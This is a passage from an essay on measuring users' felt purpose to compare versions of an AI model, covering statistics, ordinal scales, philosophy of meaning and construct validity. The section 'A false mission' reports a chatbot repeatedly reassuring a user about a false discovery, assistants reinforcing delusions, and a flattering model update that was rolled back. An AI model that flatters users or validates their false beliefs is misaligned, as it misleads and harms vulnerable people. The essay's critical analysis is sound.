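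Large samples make a small bias more dangerous because they make it statistically significant. Suppose that versions A and B are equally good for people and that uneven dropout favours B by 0.02 SD. With 500 users per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.06 SD, and the company will usually find no significant difference. With 50,000 users per version, the standard error is 0.006 SD, and the company will almost certainly conclude that B gives people a stronger sense of purpose.

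## Subjectivity and self-report

Even a purpose score with no measurement error would be subjective, and many critics object to that more than to the error. Critics who call a score subjective may mean that it describes an experience, that it comes from the person being assessed, or that it depends on the assessor's opinion. Only the last of these would make the score useless as a measurement, because two competent assessors could then give different scores without either being wrong.

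Suppose a patient with a broken wrist rates the pain at 7 out of 10. Pain exists only as experience, and the doctor has to rely on the patient's report. But how much the wrist hurts does not depend on what the doctor thinks, so a doctor who suspects the patient of exaggerating is either right or wrong.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished two senses of "subjective". Something is ontologically subjective if it exists only as somebody's experience. A claim is epistemically subjective if its truth depends on people's attitudes, and *A Compositional Model of Consciousness Based on Consciousness-Only* gives the example that red is more beautiful than green. In *John Searle and Daniel Dennett on Consciousness*, Searle asks readers to pinch their forearm. The nerve signals exist whether or not anybody experiences them, while the unpleasant sensation exists only for the person who feels it,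 who also knows about it in a way that others can't. Still, "I felt a pinch" is true or false like any other statement about the past, and "Ana feels that her life has a direction" is also true or false, even if her psychologist doubts it.

If there is a fact about how Ana feels, Ana can be wrong about it. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, a 2024 paper on biological markers of pain, criticises the view that an experience is painful simply because the person finds it so. It compares pain with depression, which also exists only in conscious beings. But psychiatrists diagnose depression partly by signs such as weight loss and disturbed sleep, and they can correct an honest patient's self-diagnosis. Someone who ticks a 6 for purpose out of pride or habit may likewise be mistaken.

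Felt meaning is harder to measure than pain in one respect, because a toothache exists before the dentist asks about it, while some people may never have considered whether their life has a clear purpose until they read the question. They may then form an opinion on the spot, influenced by their current mood. This probably happens, since cheerful music can raise meaning scores. But it can't fully explain people's answers, because the same people's answers a month apart correlate at about 0.7.

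### Preference labels are subjective too

Anyone who rejects subjective targets must also reject much of how companies already train assistants. A rater who picks the better of two responses is acting as the assessor, so preference labels depend on the assessor's opinion, while a person's report of their own sense of purpose does not.

Raters also often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes an early version of OpenAI's method, reports that two labellers agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024) reports that votes by visitors to a public website matched experts' judgements 72 to 83 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time.

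If each response wins half the time, two raters who agree on 73 per cent of comparisons have a correlation of 0.46, and two who agree on 83 per cent have a correlation of 0.66. Among the students in Guizhou, answers to single questions about the presence of meaning correlated with one another at 0.43 to 0.55. The first correlations are between raters and the second are between questions, but they suggest that companies have trained successful products on judgements about as inconsistent as answers to a single question about meaning.

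Critics can accept that companies already train on subjective preference labels and still say that those labels are bad targets too. They have some support, since OpenAI had to roll back a model update that flattered users. A company's use of one doubtful signal also does not make another signal sound. The comparison with preference labels shows only that engineers can work with subjective data.

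Critics can also point out that raters and users judge very different things. A rater compares two responses, and a second rater can read the same two. Users who report their sense of purpose must sum up their whole lives, perhaps weeks after the relevant conversations, and nobody else has the experience needed to check their answers. A user might also give only one such report a month, while a rater can compare dozens of pairs in a day.

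Raters don't need a scale to compare two responses, either, and the reward model's scores predict what share of raters will prefer one to the other. But the company can't tell from these predictions how large a difference in purpose a two-point lead represents.

### Whether one person's 7 is another's

Answers on a scale from 1 to 7 are ordinal. A 6 is more than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. Some people may also answer by more demanding standards than others. A company that averages the answers ignores both possibilities.

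In *The comparability of subjective scales*, the philosopher Michael Plant sets out the assumptions behind comparing self-reported ratings of feelings as quantities. The feeling must come in amounts, and the ratings must rise in proportion to it. The numbers must also mean the same thing for one person at different times, and for different people at the same time. Plant compares the ratings to measuring sticks, which might be bent, change length over the years or differ from person to person.

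Bent sticks alone can change which version wins. Suppose the company asks users whether their sense of purpose is low, middling or high, and gets these answers from every 100 users:

| | Low | Middling | High | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Version B | 15 | 68 | 17 | 2.02 | 2.87 |

B has seven more users than A at the high level and five more at the low level. B is ahead if the steps between levels are equal, but the same answers put A ahead if the step from low to middling is twice as large as the step from middling to high. B stays ahead only if the lower step is less than 1.4 times as large as the upper one.

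The economists Bond and Lang (2014) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that almost any ranking of groups by average happiness can be reversed in some such way. In their view, happiness varies continuously, and an answer like "pretty happy" covers a range of it. Suppose that the happiness *h* of each group follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Since only the order of people's happiness is known, an analyst may replace every *h* with e^(c*h*), for any positive number c, without changing who is happier than whom. The mean of a group then becomes

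exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

As c grows, the term with the spread σ outgrows the term with μ, so the group with the larger spread eventually comes out ahead. If that group was already ahead, the analyst can use −e^(−c*h*) instead, which puts it behind. Two groups draw level when the size of c is

c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²), ignoring the sign

The ranking is safe only if the two spreads are exactly equal, and in large samples estimates of them almost never are.

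Bond and Lang apply this to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered some families in public housing a voucher to move to a low-poverty area. Years later, families offered the voucher had a mean happiness of 0.60 on the normal curve and a spread of 0.63, while the control group had a mean of 0.44 and a spread of 0.79. The two groups are equally happy on average when c is about 1.33, and the control group is happier when c is higher. This could be true if most people gained from moving but a few had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhood and lost what had made them so.

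Bond and Lang (2019) published a shorter version of the argument in the *Journal of Political Economy*, covering nine areas of happiness research. Country rankings are among the results that change with the assumed distribution of happiness. According to a World Economic Forum article (2014), the five happiest of 57 countries are Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago, Great Britain, Ghana and Colombia if happiness follows a normal curve. If the curve has a long tail of misery instead, they are New Zealand, Sweden, Canada, Norway and Great Britain.

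### How much the ordinal problem matters

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that relabelling the answers can reverse a result only if the effect runs in different directions at different points of the scale and people use the scale in a strongly uneven way. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, for example, the shares of people answering "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell as national income rose. Average happiness fell as income rose if the steps between answers were equal, but increased if the lower step was more than 2.11 times the upper one. However, no relabelling produced a statistically significant increase.

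The company can check this by comparing A and B, for each number from 2 to 7, on the share of users who gave at least that answer. If B is ahead at every number, no relabelling of the answers can put A ahead. If B is ahead at some numbers and behind at others, as in the example above, the company needs an argument about the size of the steps between answers.

Even if one group's answers are at least as good as another's at every point on the scale, Bond and Lang would not accept this as proof that the group is happier on average, because people who give the same answer may still differ in happiness. In one of their examples, 20 per cent of group A say they are very happy, 25 per cent pretty happy and 55 per cent not too happy. In group B, the figures are 15, 30 and 55 per cent. Fitting a normal curve to each group gives A the lower mean, at −0.18 against −0.14, because A's answers imply a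 larger spread and most of both groups are at the bottom. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that rely on differences among people who give the same answer highly speculative. Bond and Lang can reply that the normal curve is an assumption too.

The dispute is partly about who has the burden of proof. Bond and Lang think that researchers must justify their choice of scale, since the answers fit many scales equally well. Plant thinks that critics need evidence that people really use scales unevenly. Plant's reason for doubting that they do is that people want to be understood, so they use a scale as they expect everybody else to. Equal steps are the obvious choice because steps can be unequal in countless ways, and nobody could guess which one a stranger had picked. For the same reason, Plant expects people to treat the ends of the scale as the best and worst that anybody experiences in real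 life.

There is some evidence for equal steps. Plant cites a study in which people marked how tall they were on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and the marks rose almost in proportion to their real height. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used data on roughly 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health predicted moving out, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital a year later. A single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables in nine of twelve comparisons, though often only slightly. The chance of leaving also fell roughly in a straight line as satisfaction rose.

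The straight line is weaker evidence for equal steps than it looks. It shows that each point of satisfaction goes with a similar change in the chance of leaving. We can conclude that each point also represents a similar amount of feeling only if we assume that the chance of leaving is proportional to feeling. Kaiser and Oswald do show that the numbers help predict people's later behaviour, which would be very surprising if people picked them arbitrarily.

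Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, estimated how uneven the steps are. Their measure is

C = √(variance of the steps / largest possible variance)

C is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if the whole scale consists of a single jump. The researchers asked 1,268 people in Britain about their life satisfaction and told half of them to treat the steps as equal. They also had people rate their height and weight before giving the real figures, and let some use sliders to show how they used the scale. The methods gave different results for which steps were larger, but C was between 0.105 and 0.151 each time. In the example of versions A and B, A overtakes B at a C of about 0.17, slightly above this range.

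Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60 per cent changed sign under some relabelling, but only 18 per cent did so with a C below 0.15. Almost none of the main results that were significant at the 5 per cent level did. Significance was less robust than sign, and results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost it. Relative effect sizes were less robust still, and the ratio between the effects of unemployment and income could vary tenfold. A company could therefore be fairly confident that B raised purpose scores more than A if the difference was highly significant, but it should not claim that B's effect was half as large as the effect of a new job.

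All this evidence comes from happiness, satisfaction, height and weight. Plant thinks it extends to meaning, but his main reason for believing that feelings come in amounts is that pains and pleasures differ in intensity. Felt meaning is partly a judgement about one's life, so that reason may not fully apply to it. Questionnaires with several items add a complication, because averaging a person's five answers treats the steps on the answer scale as equal even before the company compares one person with another.

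Random assignment should make easily contented and demanding users about equally common in both groups, so their private standards cannot by themselves create a gap between A and B. This holds only if the assistant does not change those standards. Such a change, called response shift, is a matter of validity. The evidence that people share a scale is mixed. Plant cites surveys in which people largely agreed on how positive words such as "good" and "terrible" are, on a scale from 0 to 10, but people could agree about words and still feel different things when they use them. Bond and Lang (2018) tested whether different groups used the answers in the same way, assuming a normal curve or a stretched version of it, and rejected that hypothesis in every case. A trial does not need a shared scale, but users whose answers range over all seven numbers will still affect its average more than users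 who stay between 4 and 5.

Random assignment doesn't make the steps on a response scale equal. Bond and Lang could still reverse the result of Moving to Opportunity, a randomised experiment. However, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that estimates from trials, natural experiments and policy reforms were about 17 percentage points less likely to be reversible than those for ordinary personal characteristics. The company can also avoid averages. Bond and Lang accept that the Moving to Opportunity vouchers raised the share of people who called themselves very happy, whatever happened to the mean. If the company decides in advance that what matters is how many users report little or no purpose, it can compare the shares who do.

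### Felt meaning is not meaning

Even if the company has solved all of this and knows that users of B feel more purpose, a critic can still say that it has measured the wrong thing, because a life can feel meaningful without being meaningful. This is the strongest form of the complaint about subjectivity, and improving the questionnaires doesn't resolve it.

The philosopher Richard Taylor gave the standard example in *Good and Evil* (1970). In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor imagines that the gods, out of pity, implant in him an irrational desire to roll stones. Sisyphus now spends eternity doing exactly what he wants, and he would presumably get the top score on every questionnaire item about purpose. Taylor concludes that this life has meaning, because meaning comes from a person's own will to do what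 they are doing.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf argues that a meaningful life requires both fulfilment and engagement with something worth caring about. A Sisyphus who was content to roll his stone forever would meet only the first condition. She adds that people who find an activity fulfilling usually see something good in it apart from their own enjoyment, and they can be wrong about that. On this account, someone who says "my life has a clear sense of purpose" may be making a claim about more than a feeling.

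Thaddeus Metz goes further in *Meaning in Life* (2013). He argues that meaning comes from using one's reason in a positive way towards the most fundamental conditions of human life, as great moral reformers, scientists and artists have done, whether or not one enjoys it. On his view, a physicist who makes a major discovery but feels empty throughout would still have a meaningful life, even though she would score low on a self-report measure of meaning.

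Subjectivists such as Taylor can ask where this worth comes from. Taylor imagines Sisyphus's stones staying at the top and becoming a beautiful temple, but he objects that temples crumble and that Sisyphus, once he finished, would have nothing left to do except look at it. Subjectivists also suspect that lists of worthy activities reflect the tastes of the philosophers who write them. That suspicion would be more justified if a technology company wrote the list for hundreds of millions of users.

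Abdallah and Mahoney define eudaimonia and eudaimonic feelings separately, and recommend that surveys of subjective well-being focus on the feelings. Such surveys need not claim to measure eudaimonia itself. *The Model and the Tree*, a Cosmos Institute essay on AI and flourishing, questions whether any such feeling could be the right goal. Drawing on Aristotle and John Stuart Mill, it argues that flourishing is an activity people must direct themselves, so a life in which a system made all the right choices might be pleasant without being one's own. On this view, a user who happily followed an assistant's plan could report more purpose while flourishing less. This objection applies more to using a score to steer people than to asking them how they feel.

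### A false mission

In August 2025, the *New York Times* described a Canadian recruiter who had spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He started with a question about pi and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that endangered the encryption protecting the internet. He contacted security agencies to warn them. He asked the chatbot more than fifty times whether it was all real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing this after another chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him that the story was almost certainly false, and he was devastated.

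Anderson and colleagues cite similar press reports. In one, a late-night conversation grew into a story that consumed the user. The assistant kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating got worse, and requests for a sanity check did not slow this down. Relatives who read such conversations said that users had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as part of their evidence. Some of these episodes ended in involuntary hospitalisation or jail.

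Nobody gave the recruiter a questionnaire during those weeks, but he would probably have rated "I pursue one or more big purposes in my life" highly. His answer could have been sincere and accurate about how he felt, even though his life was getting worse.

The recruiter differs from the contented Sisyphus, who knows that the stone will roll back. The recruiter was wrong about the facts, and he wanted to have made a discovery, not just to feel that he had. So even a subjectivist who doesn't share Wolf's or Metz's ideas about worth can think that something had gone wrong, if they tie meaning to achieving what one cares about. Only someone who equates meaning with the feeling has to count those weeks as a gain in meaning, and even they can count the lost sleep and the collapse afterwards as harms.

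Such cases would barely affect the company's average. If version B gave one user in a thousand a false mission, and those users each scored two points higher as a result, the average would rise by 0.002. Serious harm to these users would thus count as a small benefit, and a larger sample would not reveal the mistake. The company would have to look for such cases in other ways, such as asking about sleep, work and contact with friends, or asking again after several months.

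How much a higher purpose score supports depends on the view of meaning:

| View of meaning | What a valid rise in scores supports | What the company would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning is the feeling | Users' lives have more meaning while the feeling lasts | Nothing more about meaning, though perhaps something about harm |
| Meaning is achieving what one cares about | Users believe that they are doing so | That their beliefs are true |
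| Wolf: fulfilment and worth | Users probably have more of the fulfilment | That what fulfils them is worth caring about |
| Metz: worth without any need for fulfilment | Users feel better about their lives | What they are doing with their lives |

On all these views, the company may say that users of B feel more purpose than users of A. On Wolf's view, a fall in scores is also more informative than a rise, because fulfilment is necessary for meaning but not sufficient. Users who lose all sense of purpose have lost something that a meaningful life requires, but a rise may only show that users, like a contented Sisyphus, are fulfilled by something pointless.

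## Validity of meaning and purpose scores

The company can say that users of B feel more purpose than users of A only if it assumes that its questionnaire measures felt purpose. A reliable score may still measure something else. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) mentions a test of how well people interpret data. Scores reflected reasoning skill, but they also depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question was about. A stable habit like this makes scores more reliable, and a habit of agreeing with statements about purpose would do the same.

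### What makes a score valid

The AI company has no correct record of how much purpose each user feels, so it can't validate a purpose test the way an employer validates an aptitude test, by checking scores against how well new staff later do their jobs. Cronbach and Meehl's approach for such cases is to treat "this test measures purpose" as a hypothesis within a theory that relates purpose to other constructs and to things people can observe. They call the theory's system of laws a nomological network, and researchers validate the test by deriving predictions from it and checking them.

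In their illustration, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The anxiety explanation becomes more plausible if the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and the ambition explanation becomes less plausible if the scores are unrelated to the students' career aims. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be at fault.

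Cronbach and Meehl want researchers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. If a creativity test correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, they tentatively attribute at least 36 per cent of its reliable variance (0.60²) to creativity. If it also correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which they assume is unrelated to creativity, at least 16 per cent is irrelevant. For the presence scale of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, the higher of its two correlations with friends' ratings, 0.39, gives a lower bound of 15 per cent. Its average correlation of 0.44 with life satisfaction, self-esteem and optimism would give an upper bound of 81 per cent (1 − 0.44²) if felt meaning were unrelated to those three, but it is related to them. Psychologists rarely attempt even rough estimates like these. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack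 concludes that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself. An assessment may be too narrow (construct underrepresentation) or may measure things unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). A purpose questionnaire that asked only about careers would be too narrow for retired users, and one written in difficult English would partly measure reading ability. Messick also counts the social consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity. If a company dropped a version of its AI system that had helped retired users because a careers-only questionnaire missed the benefit, the harm would come from poor measurement. If the questionnaire was sound and people still objected to the company's choice, the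 dispute would be about policy.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out the claims based on the scores and checking each one. The company might claim that users of B scored higher, that B increased their felt purpose, and that it should therefore release B. More ambitious claims need more evidence, and evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use. For example, B might increase felt purpose but also make users sleep less.

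Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other measures are not enough. On this definition, the company must be able to explain how a person's sense of purpose leads them to tick a 5 rather than a 4. That is hard to do for people who have never thought about their purpose and make up an answer on the spot.

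*The End of Construct Validity* defends a similar position by pointing to absurd consequences of the mainstream view. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measurements of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, were valid until chemists refuted the theory. Messick or Kane could reply that people can be justified in drawing a conclusion that later turns out to be false. The company needs both ideas, because Borsboom and colleagues describe what has to be true for the score to measure purpose, while Kane's approach helps the company decide whether it has enough evidence to act.

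### Coverage and agreement with other measures

The shortest measures are the most likely to leave something out. In *Advancing the Science of Well-Being*, Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021) reject a proposal to measure well-being in large surveys with one to six questions. They argue that nobody would measure depression or intelligence with a single question. They also dispute that people won't answer more questions, citing response rates of 81 to 89 per cent for the lengthy questionnaires in Midlife in the United States, a long-running study.

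This objection is strong against calling one question a measure of well-being, but weaker if the company only claims to measure purpose. Abdallah and Mahoney suggest measuring twelve elements of eudaimonia, four of them as a core set. Adding all twelve scores together would measure eudaimonia more fully but purpose less accurately, because the total could rise when something other than purpose improved. The single OECD question on whether the things one does are worthwhile is too narrow to measure purpose, since somebody can find each day's work worthwhile and have no idea where their life is going.

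Agreement between two purpose questionnaires is weak evidence that either one measures purpose, because the same person fills in both and brings the same answering habits to them. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed addressing this kind of problem by measuring several traits, each by several methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree even if the methods differ, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits that share a method.

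Students' scores on the presence scale agreed less with their friends' ratings of the same trait than with their own answers about life satisfaction, self-esteem and optimism. This may be because the students rated all of these traits themselves, or because the traits really are correlated and friends miss much of what somebody feels. Friends' ratings therefore provide only weak support for the scale.

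### Mood, satisfaction and depression

Measurement error makes constructs look more distinct than they are. To correct for it, researchers divide the correlation between two scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If all the reliabilities are 0.85, the presence scale's average correlation with general well-being rises from 0.44 to 0.52, and the Purpose in Life Test's rises from 0.70 to 0.82. The presence scale measures something that overlaps with well-being but is clearly distinct from it, which is much harder to argue for the Purpose in Life Test.

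In the experiments with cheerful music, mood may have raised meaning scores in two ways. It may have increased felt meaning, which then raised the scores, or it may have raised them directly by making people generous with high numbers. Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, only the direct effect makes the scores less valid. *Positive Affect and the Experience of Meaning in Life* (2006), by Laura King and colleagues, suggests that good moods may predispose people to feel that life is meaningful. If so, the music changed felt meaning, and the scores correctly recorded the change.

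If B cheers people up and this helps them see a direction in their lives, adjusting for mood removes part of the effect the company wants to measure. Instead of simply subtracting the effect of mood, the company would do better to measure mood separately and send the questionnaire a few days after a conversation, when any brief lift has faded. An effect that disappears within two days matters little to a company that promises a lasting sense of purpose, whether or not better mood produced it.

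Depression is a harder case because it lasts longer and because losing interest in things and feeling hopeless are close to lacking purpose. Suppose that B improves depression scores by 0.15 SD and purpose scores by 0.05 SD, and that the two scores correlate at 0.5 in the population. People whose depression scores are 0.15 SD better than the mean would then have purpose scores about 0.075 SD better, on average. B's improvement in purpose is smaller than that, so the result gives no sign that B affects purpose in particular. This check is rough because differences between people need not match the changes that a treatment causes, but the company can make it only if it asks about both depression and purpose.

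### Predicting health and responding to treatment

If purpose helps people look after themselves and cope with stress, those with higher scores should live longer. Ryff and colleagues cite several studies that found this. Hill and Turiano (2014) followed more than 6,000 American adults for 14 years, during which 569 died. Each additional standard deviation of purpose was associated with about a 15 per cent lower risk of death, even after adjustment for other aspects of psychological well-being. A meta-analysis by Cohen, Bavishi and Rozanski (2016) combined ten studies with about 136,000 participants and found that people with a strong sense of purpose had about a 17 per cent lower risk of death.

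Illness is the obvious confounder, since it can both shorten people's lives and stop them from doing what gives their lives purpose. Steptoe, Deaton and Stone (2015) followed about 9,000 older people in England for eight and a half years. Of the quarter with the highest eudaimonic well-being, 9 per cent died, compared with 29 per cent of the quarter with the lowest. The highest quarter's risk of death was about two thirds lower before the researchers adjusted for age, health, wealth and other differences, and about 30 per cent lower afterwards. Better data on illness might shrink the gap further. Undiagnosed illness could conceivably explain all of Hill and Turiano's 15 per cent reduction in risk. To do so, it would have to be associated with both low purpose and death by a risk ratio of about 1.6 each, beyond everything they adjusted for.

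Confounding matters less for validity than for health advice. Arbitrary answers would not predict death, so the studies are evidence that purpose questionnaires measure something real and important, though what they measure might partly be health. But the company cannot conclude that raising scores prolongs lives. Even if the whole association were causal, a 0.05 SD increase would reduce the risk of death by only about 0.8 per cent.

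These studies compare people with one another, but the company wants to detect a change, so trials of treatments are more relevant. Ryff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Weiss, Westerhof and Bohlmeijer (2016) of 27 randomised trials with 3,579 participants. It tested whether psychological interventions can increase well-being as Ryff defines it, with purpose as one of six components. The average effect was 0.44 SD at the end of treatment and 0.22 SD two to ten months later. Higher-quality trials found smaller effects.

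So scores of this kind respond when people try hard to change them, but part of the response may be coaching. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test is a good measure of intellectual functioning if their schoolwork also improves, and a poor one if it doesn't. A therapist who spends eight sessions discussing life goals also teaches patients what a good answer to a question about life goals sounds like, and an assistant could do the same. To tell coaching from real improvement, researchers must look at what people do outside the questionnaire, such as whether they pursue the goals they name. The effects of therapy are also several times larger than those the company expects, so these trials don't show that the questionnaires can detect a difference of 0.05 SD.

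### Comparing purpose across cultures

A questionnaire has measurement invariance between two groups if people with the same amount of the construct give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test for this with a model of each item:

answer to item *j* = τⱼ + λⱼη + error

Here η is the person's felt purpose. The loading λⱼ is how strongly the answer to item j rises with purpose, and the intercept τⱼ is the expected answer when η is zero. Researchers first check that the same items belong together in both groups (configural invariance), then that the loadings are equal (metric invariance), and then that the intercepts are equal (scalar invariance). If the loadings are equal, researchers can compare how purpose relates to other variables, such as income, in the two groups. To compare average levels of purpose, they also need equal intercepts.

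A small failure of invariance can matter a lot when effects are small. If B often uses the word "direction", its users may agree more readily with an item that contains it, without feeling more purpose. If this raises the item's intercept by 0.5, the average of the five items rises by 0.1, which is the whole gap between A and B. The invariance test can detect this because the intercepts of the other four items don't change.

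It can't detect a change that affects every item in proportion to its loading. If people in one country give higher numbers across the board, so that every intercept is larger by λⱼ*c*, their answers are

τⱼ + λⱼ*c* + λⱼη = τⱼ + λⱼ(η + *c*)

which are the same answers as those of people who simply have *c* more purpose. A successful test of invariance therefore rules out differences between items but not a difference in how people use the scale as a whole.

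The Global Flourishing Study asks more than 200,000 people in 22 countries to rate from 0 to 10 whether the things they do are worthwhile and whether they understand their purpose in life. Two questions provide too little information to test the model above properly. In the first round, Indonesia had the highest average on an overall index of flourishing and Japan had the lowest. Indonesians may well be flourishing more, but Japanese respondents may also be more reluctant to praise their own lives, and we can't tell from the averages alone how much each explanation contributes.

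Links with health can also differ between cultures. Ryff and colleagues report that pleasant feelings such as happiness matter less for biological health in Japan than in the United States, and that unpleasant feelings are not linked with poor health in Japan. If the company validated its questionnaire by using the scores to predict Americans' health, it can't assume that the same scores predict the health of its Japanese users. It can still compare A and B within Japan, because random assignment should make the two groups about equally reluctant to praise their lives. But if users report more purpose in Jakarta than in Osaka, the company should not conclude that the assistant works better in Jakarta.

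### Response shift

Random assignment does not cancel out response shift, a change in how people judge their lives, because the assistant causes this change only in the group that uses it. Psychologists have studied response shift mostly in patients, who sometimes report a good quality of life despite serious illness. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) divide response shift into changes in a person's standards, priorities and understanding of the question.

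Suppose Marta has a steady job and thinks it gives her about as much purpose as anyone can expect. With an AI assistant's help, she starts a repair workshop for her neighbours and meets people who have devoted their lives to a cause. Her life now has more direction, but she also expects more of it, and her purpose score falls. Paul's assistant keeps telling him that getting through the day is purpose enough. He drops his evening course and stops expecting much, and his score rises.

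Suppose an all-knowing observer could rate the purpose in a person's life from 0 to 10, and that the person's own answer equals 4 plus that rating minus the rating they regard as normal.

| | Purpose, before and after | Standard, before and after | Score, before and after | Later rating of the starting point | Change from that rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 5 → 6 | 4 → 6.5 | 5 → 3.5 | 2.5 | +1 |
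| Paul | 5 → 4.5 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 5.5 | 6 | −0.5 |

The company would count Marta as a failure and Paul as a success. Whether their scores are wrong depends on what the company claims they show. If Marta feels that her life has less purpose because she now compares it with more ambitious lives, her score is an accurate report of felt purpose, but the company would be mistaken to infer that her life has got worse. If she feels as much purpose as ever but now reserves high numbers for people who run charities, her score is also an inaccurate report of felt purpose.

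A person's score can change because their priorities do. For example, a man might rate his career at 3 and his family life at 6, and give his career 70 per cent of the weight and his family 30 per cent when he judges his life as a whole. His overall score is then 3.9. If conversations with the assistant persuade him to reverse those weights, his score rises to 5.1, although neither his career nor his family life has changed. He might consider his new priorities wiser, and he may be right. In the third form, the person comes to understand the question differently, for instance by taking "purpose" to mean service to others when they once took it to mean a career goal.

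The simplest test is to ask people at the end to rate how much purpose they had at the start. Since they use their present standards for both ratings, the difference should show the real change. This gives the right answer for both Marta and Paul in the table. But it relies on memory, and people tend to reconstruct the past from their ideas about how they must have changed. Somebody who has spent three months with an assistant would like to think that it helped, and can remember the beginning as worse than it was, so that the scores show an improvement that didn't happen. An assistant that often tells users how far they have come would encourage this error.

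Anchoring vignettes can detect changes in people's standards without relying on memory. Participants rate their own sense of purpose and that of an imaginary person, such as Tom, who has plans for next year but often wonders whether they are worth the effort. Since Tom's description stays the same, a fall in Marta's rating of him from 5 to 2.5 would show that her standards had risen. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues (2004) used vignettes to compare how much say people felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say more highly than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed when the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of imaginary citizens.

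The vignette method assumes that people judge themselves and Tom by the same standard, and that everybody sees the same amount of purpose in Tom's life. The second assumption fails if the assistant has changed what users mean by purpose. Someone who has come to value service to others will see less purpose in Tom's private plans than before, even if their standards are no higher. Vignettes are therefore more useful when users' standards have changed than when their understanding of purpose has.

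Researchers can also look for response shift by applying the model of items from the previous section to the same people at two times. A changed intercept suggests changed standards, a changed loading suggests changed priorities, and a change in which items belong together suggests a new understanding. But if Marta becomes stricter about every item in proportion to its loading, the change will look like a loss of purpose in the model. The company would benefit from using more than one method and asking some users why their answers changed.

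### Missing theory and missing quantities

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, the philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept the logic of construct validation, which weighs many kinds of evidence about a construct against one another. But they argue that in practice it does not secure valid measures of well-being, because researchers are "theory avoidant": they concentrate on statistical tests and largely ignore what philosophers have written about well-being. For example, a factor analysis can show that eleven items form three groups, but not whether those groups are what matters in a life.

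The company can reasonably reply that it doesn't need a theory of well-being to measure a feeling, as long as it claims only that users of B feel that their lives have more direction and leaves open how much this contributes to a good life. This reply doesn't help a company that calls its score a measure of flourishing. Even the modest claim needs some theory, because somebody must decide whether a feeling of direction that comes from a good mood counts. Cronbach and Meehl would agree with much of the criticism, since they wrote that people who reject a test author's theory cannot accept the author's validation and have to validate the test for themselves.

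Anyone who worries that the steps on an answer scale are unequal is assuming that there are amounts of purpose for the steps to measure. The psychologist Joel Michell argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that psychologists have never properly tested whether the attributes they study are quantities, and that most hardly recognise this as a hypothesis. Perhaps one person can have more purpose than another, as one argument can be more convincing than another, without there being any fact about how much more.

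Michell thinks the hypothesis that purpose is a quantity can be tested with the theory of additive conjoint measurement. If people's purpose and the easiness of items are quantities that add up to produce agreement, some orderings must follow from others. Suppose Ana is more likely to agree with item 1 than Ben is with item 2, and Ben is more likely to agree with item 3 than Cara is with item 1. Then Ana must be more likely to agree with item 3 than Cara is with item 2. This follows from adding the two inequalities, because Ben's purpose and the easiness of item 1 appear on both sides and cancel. If people's answers often violated such conditions, purpose would not be a quantity of this kind.

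Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological*, reply that the argument bears on classical test theory but is largely irrelevant to item response theory. Models of that kind predict each answer from the person's position θ and the item's difficulty *b*. In the simplest of them, the probability of agreeing is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

which is the same curve that engineers use to fit reward models. Because such a model makes predictions about patterns of answers, data can count against it. In his rejoinder, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell answers that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models, and that nothing in the reply refutes him.

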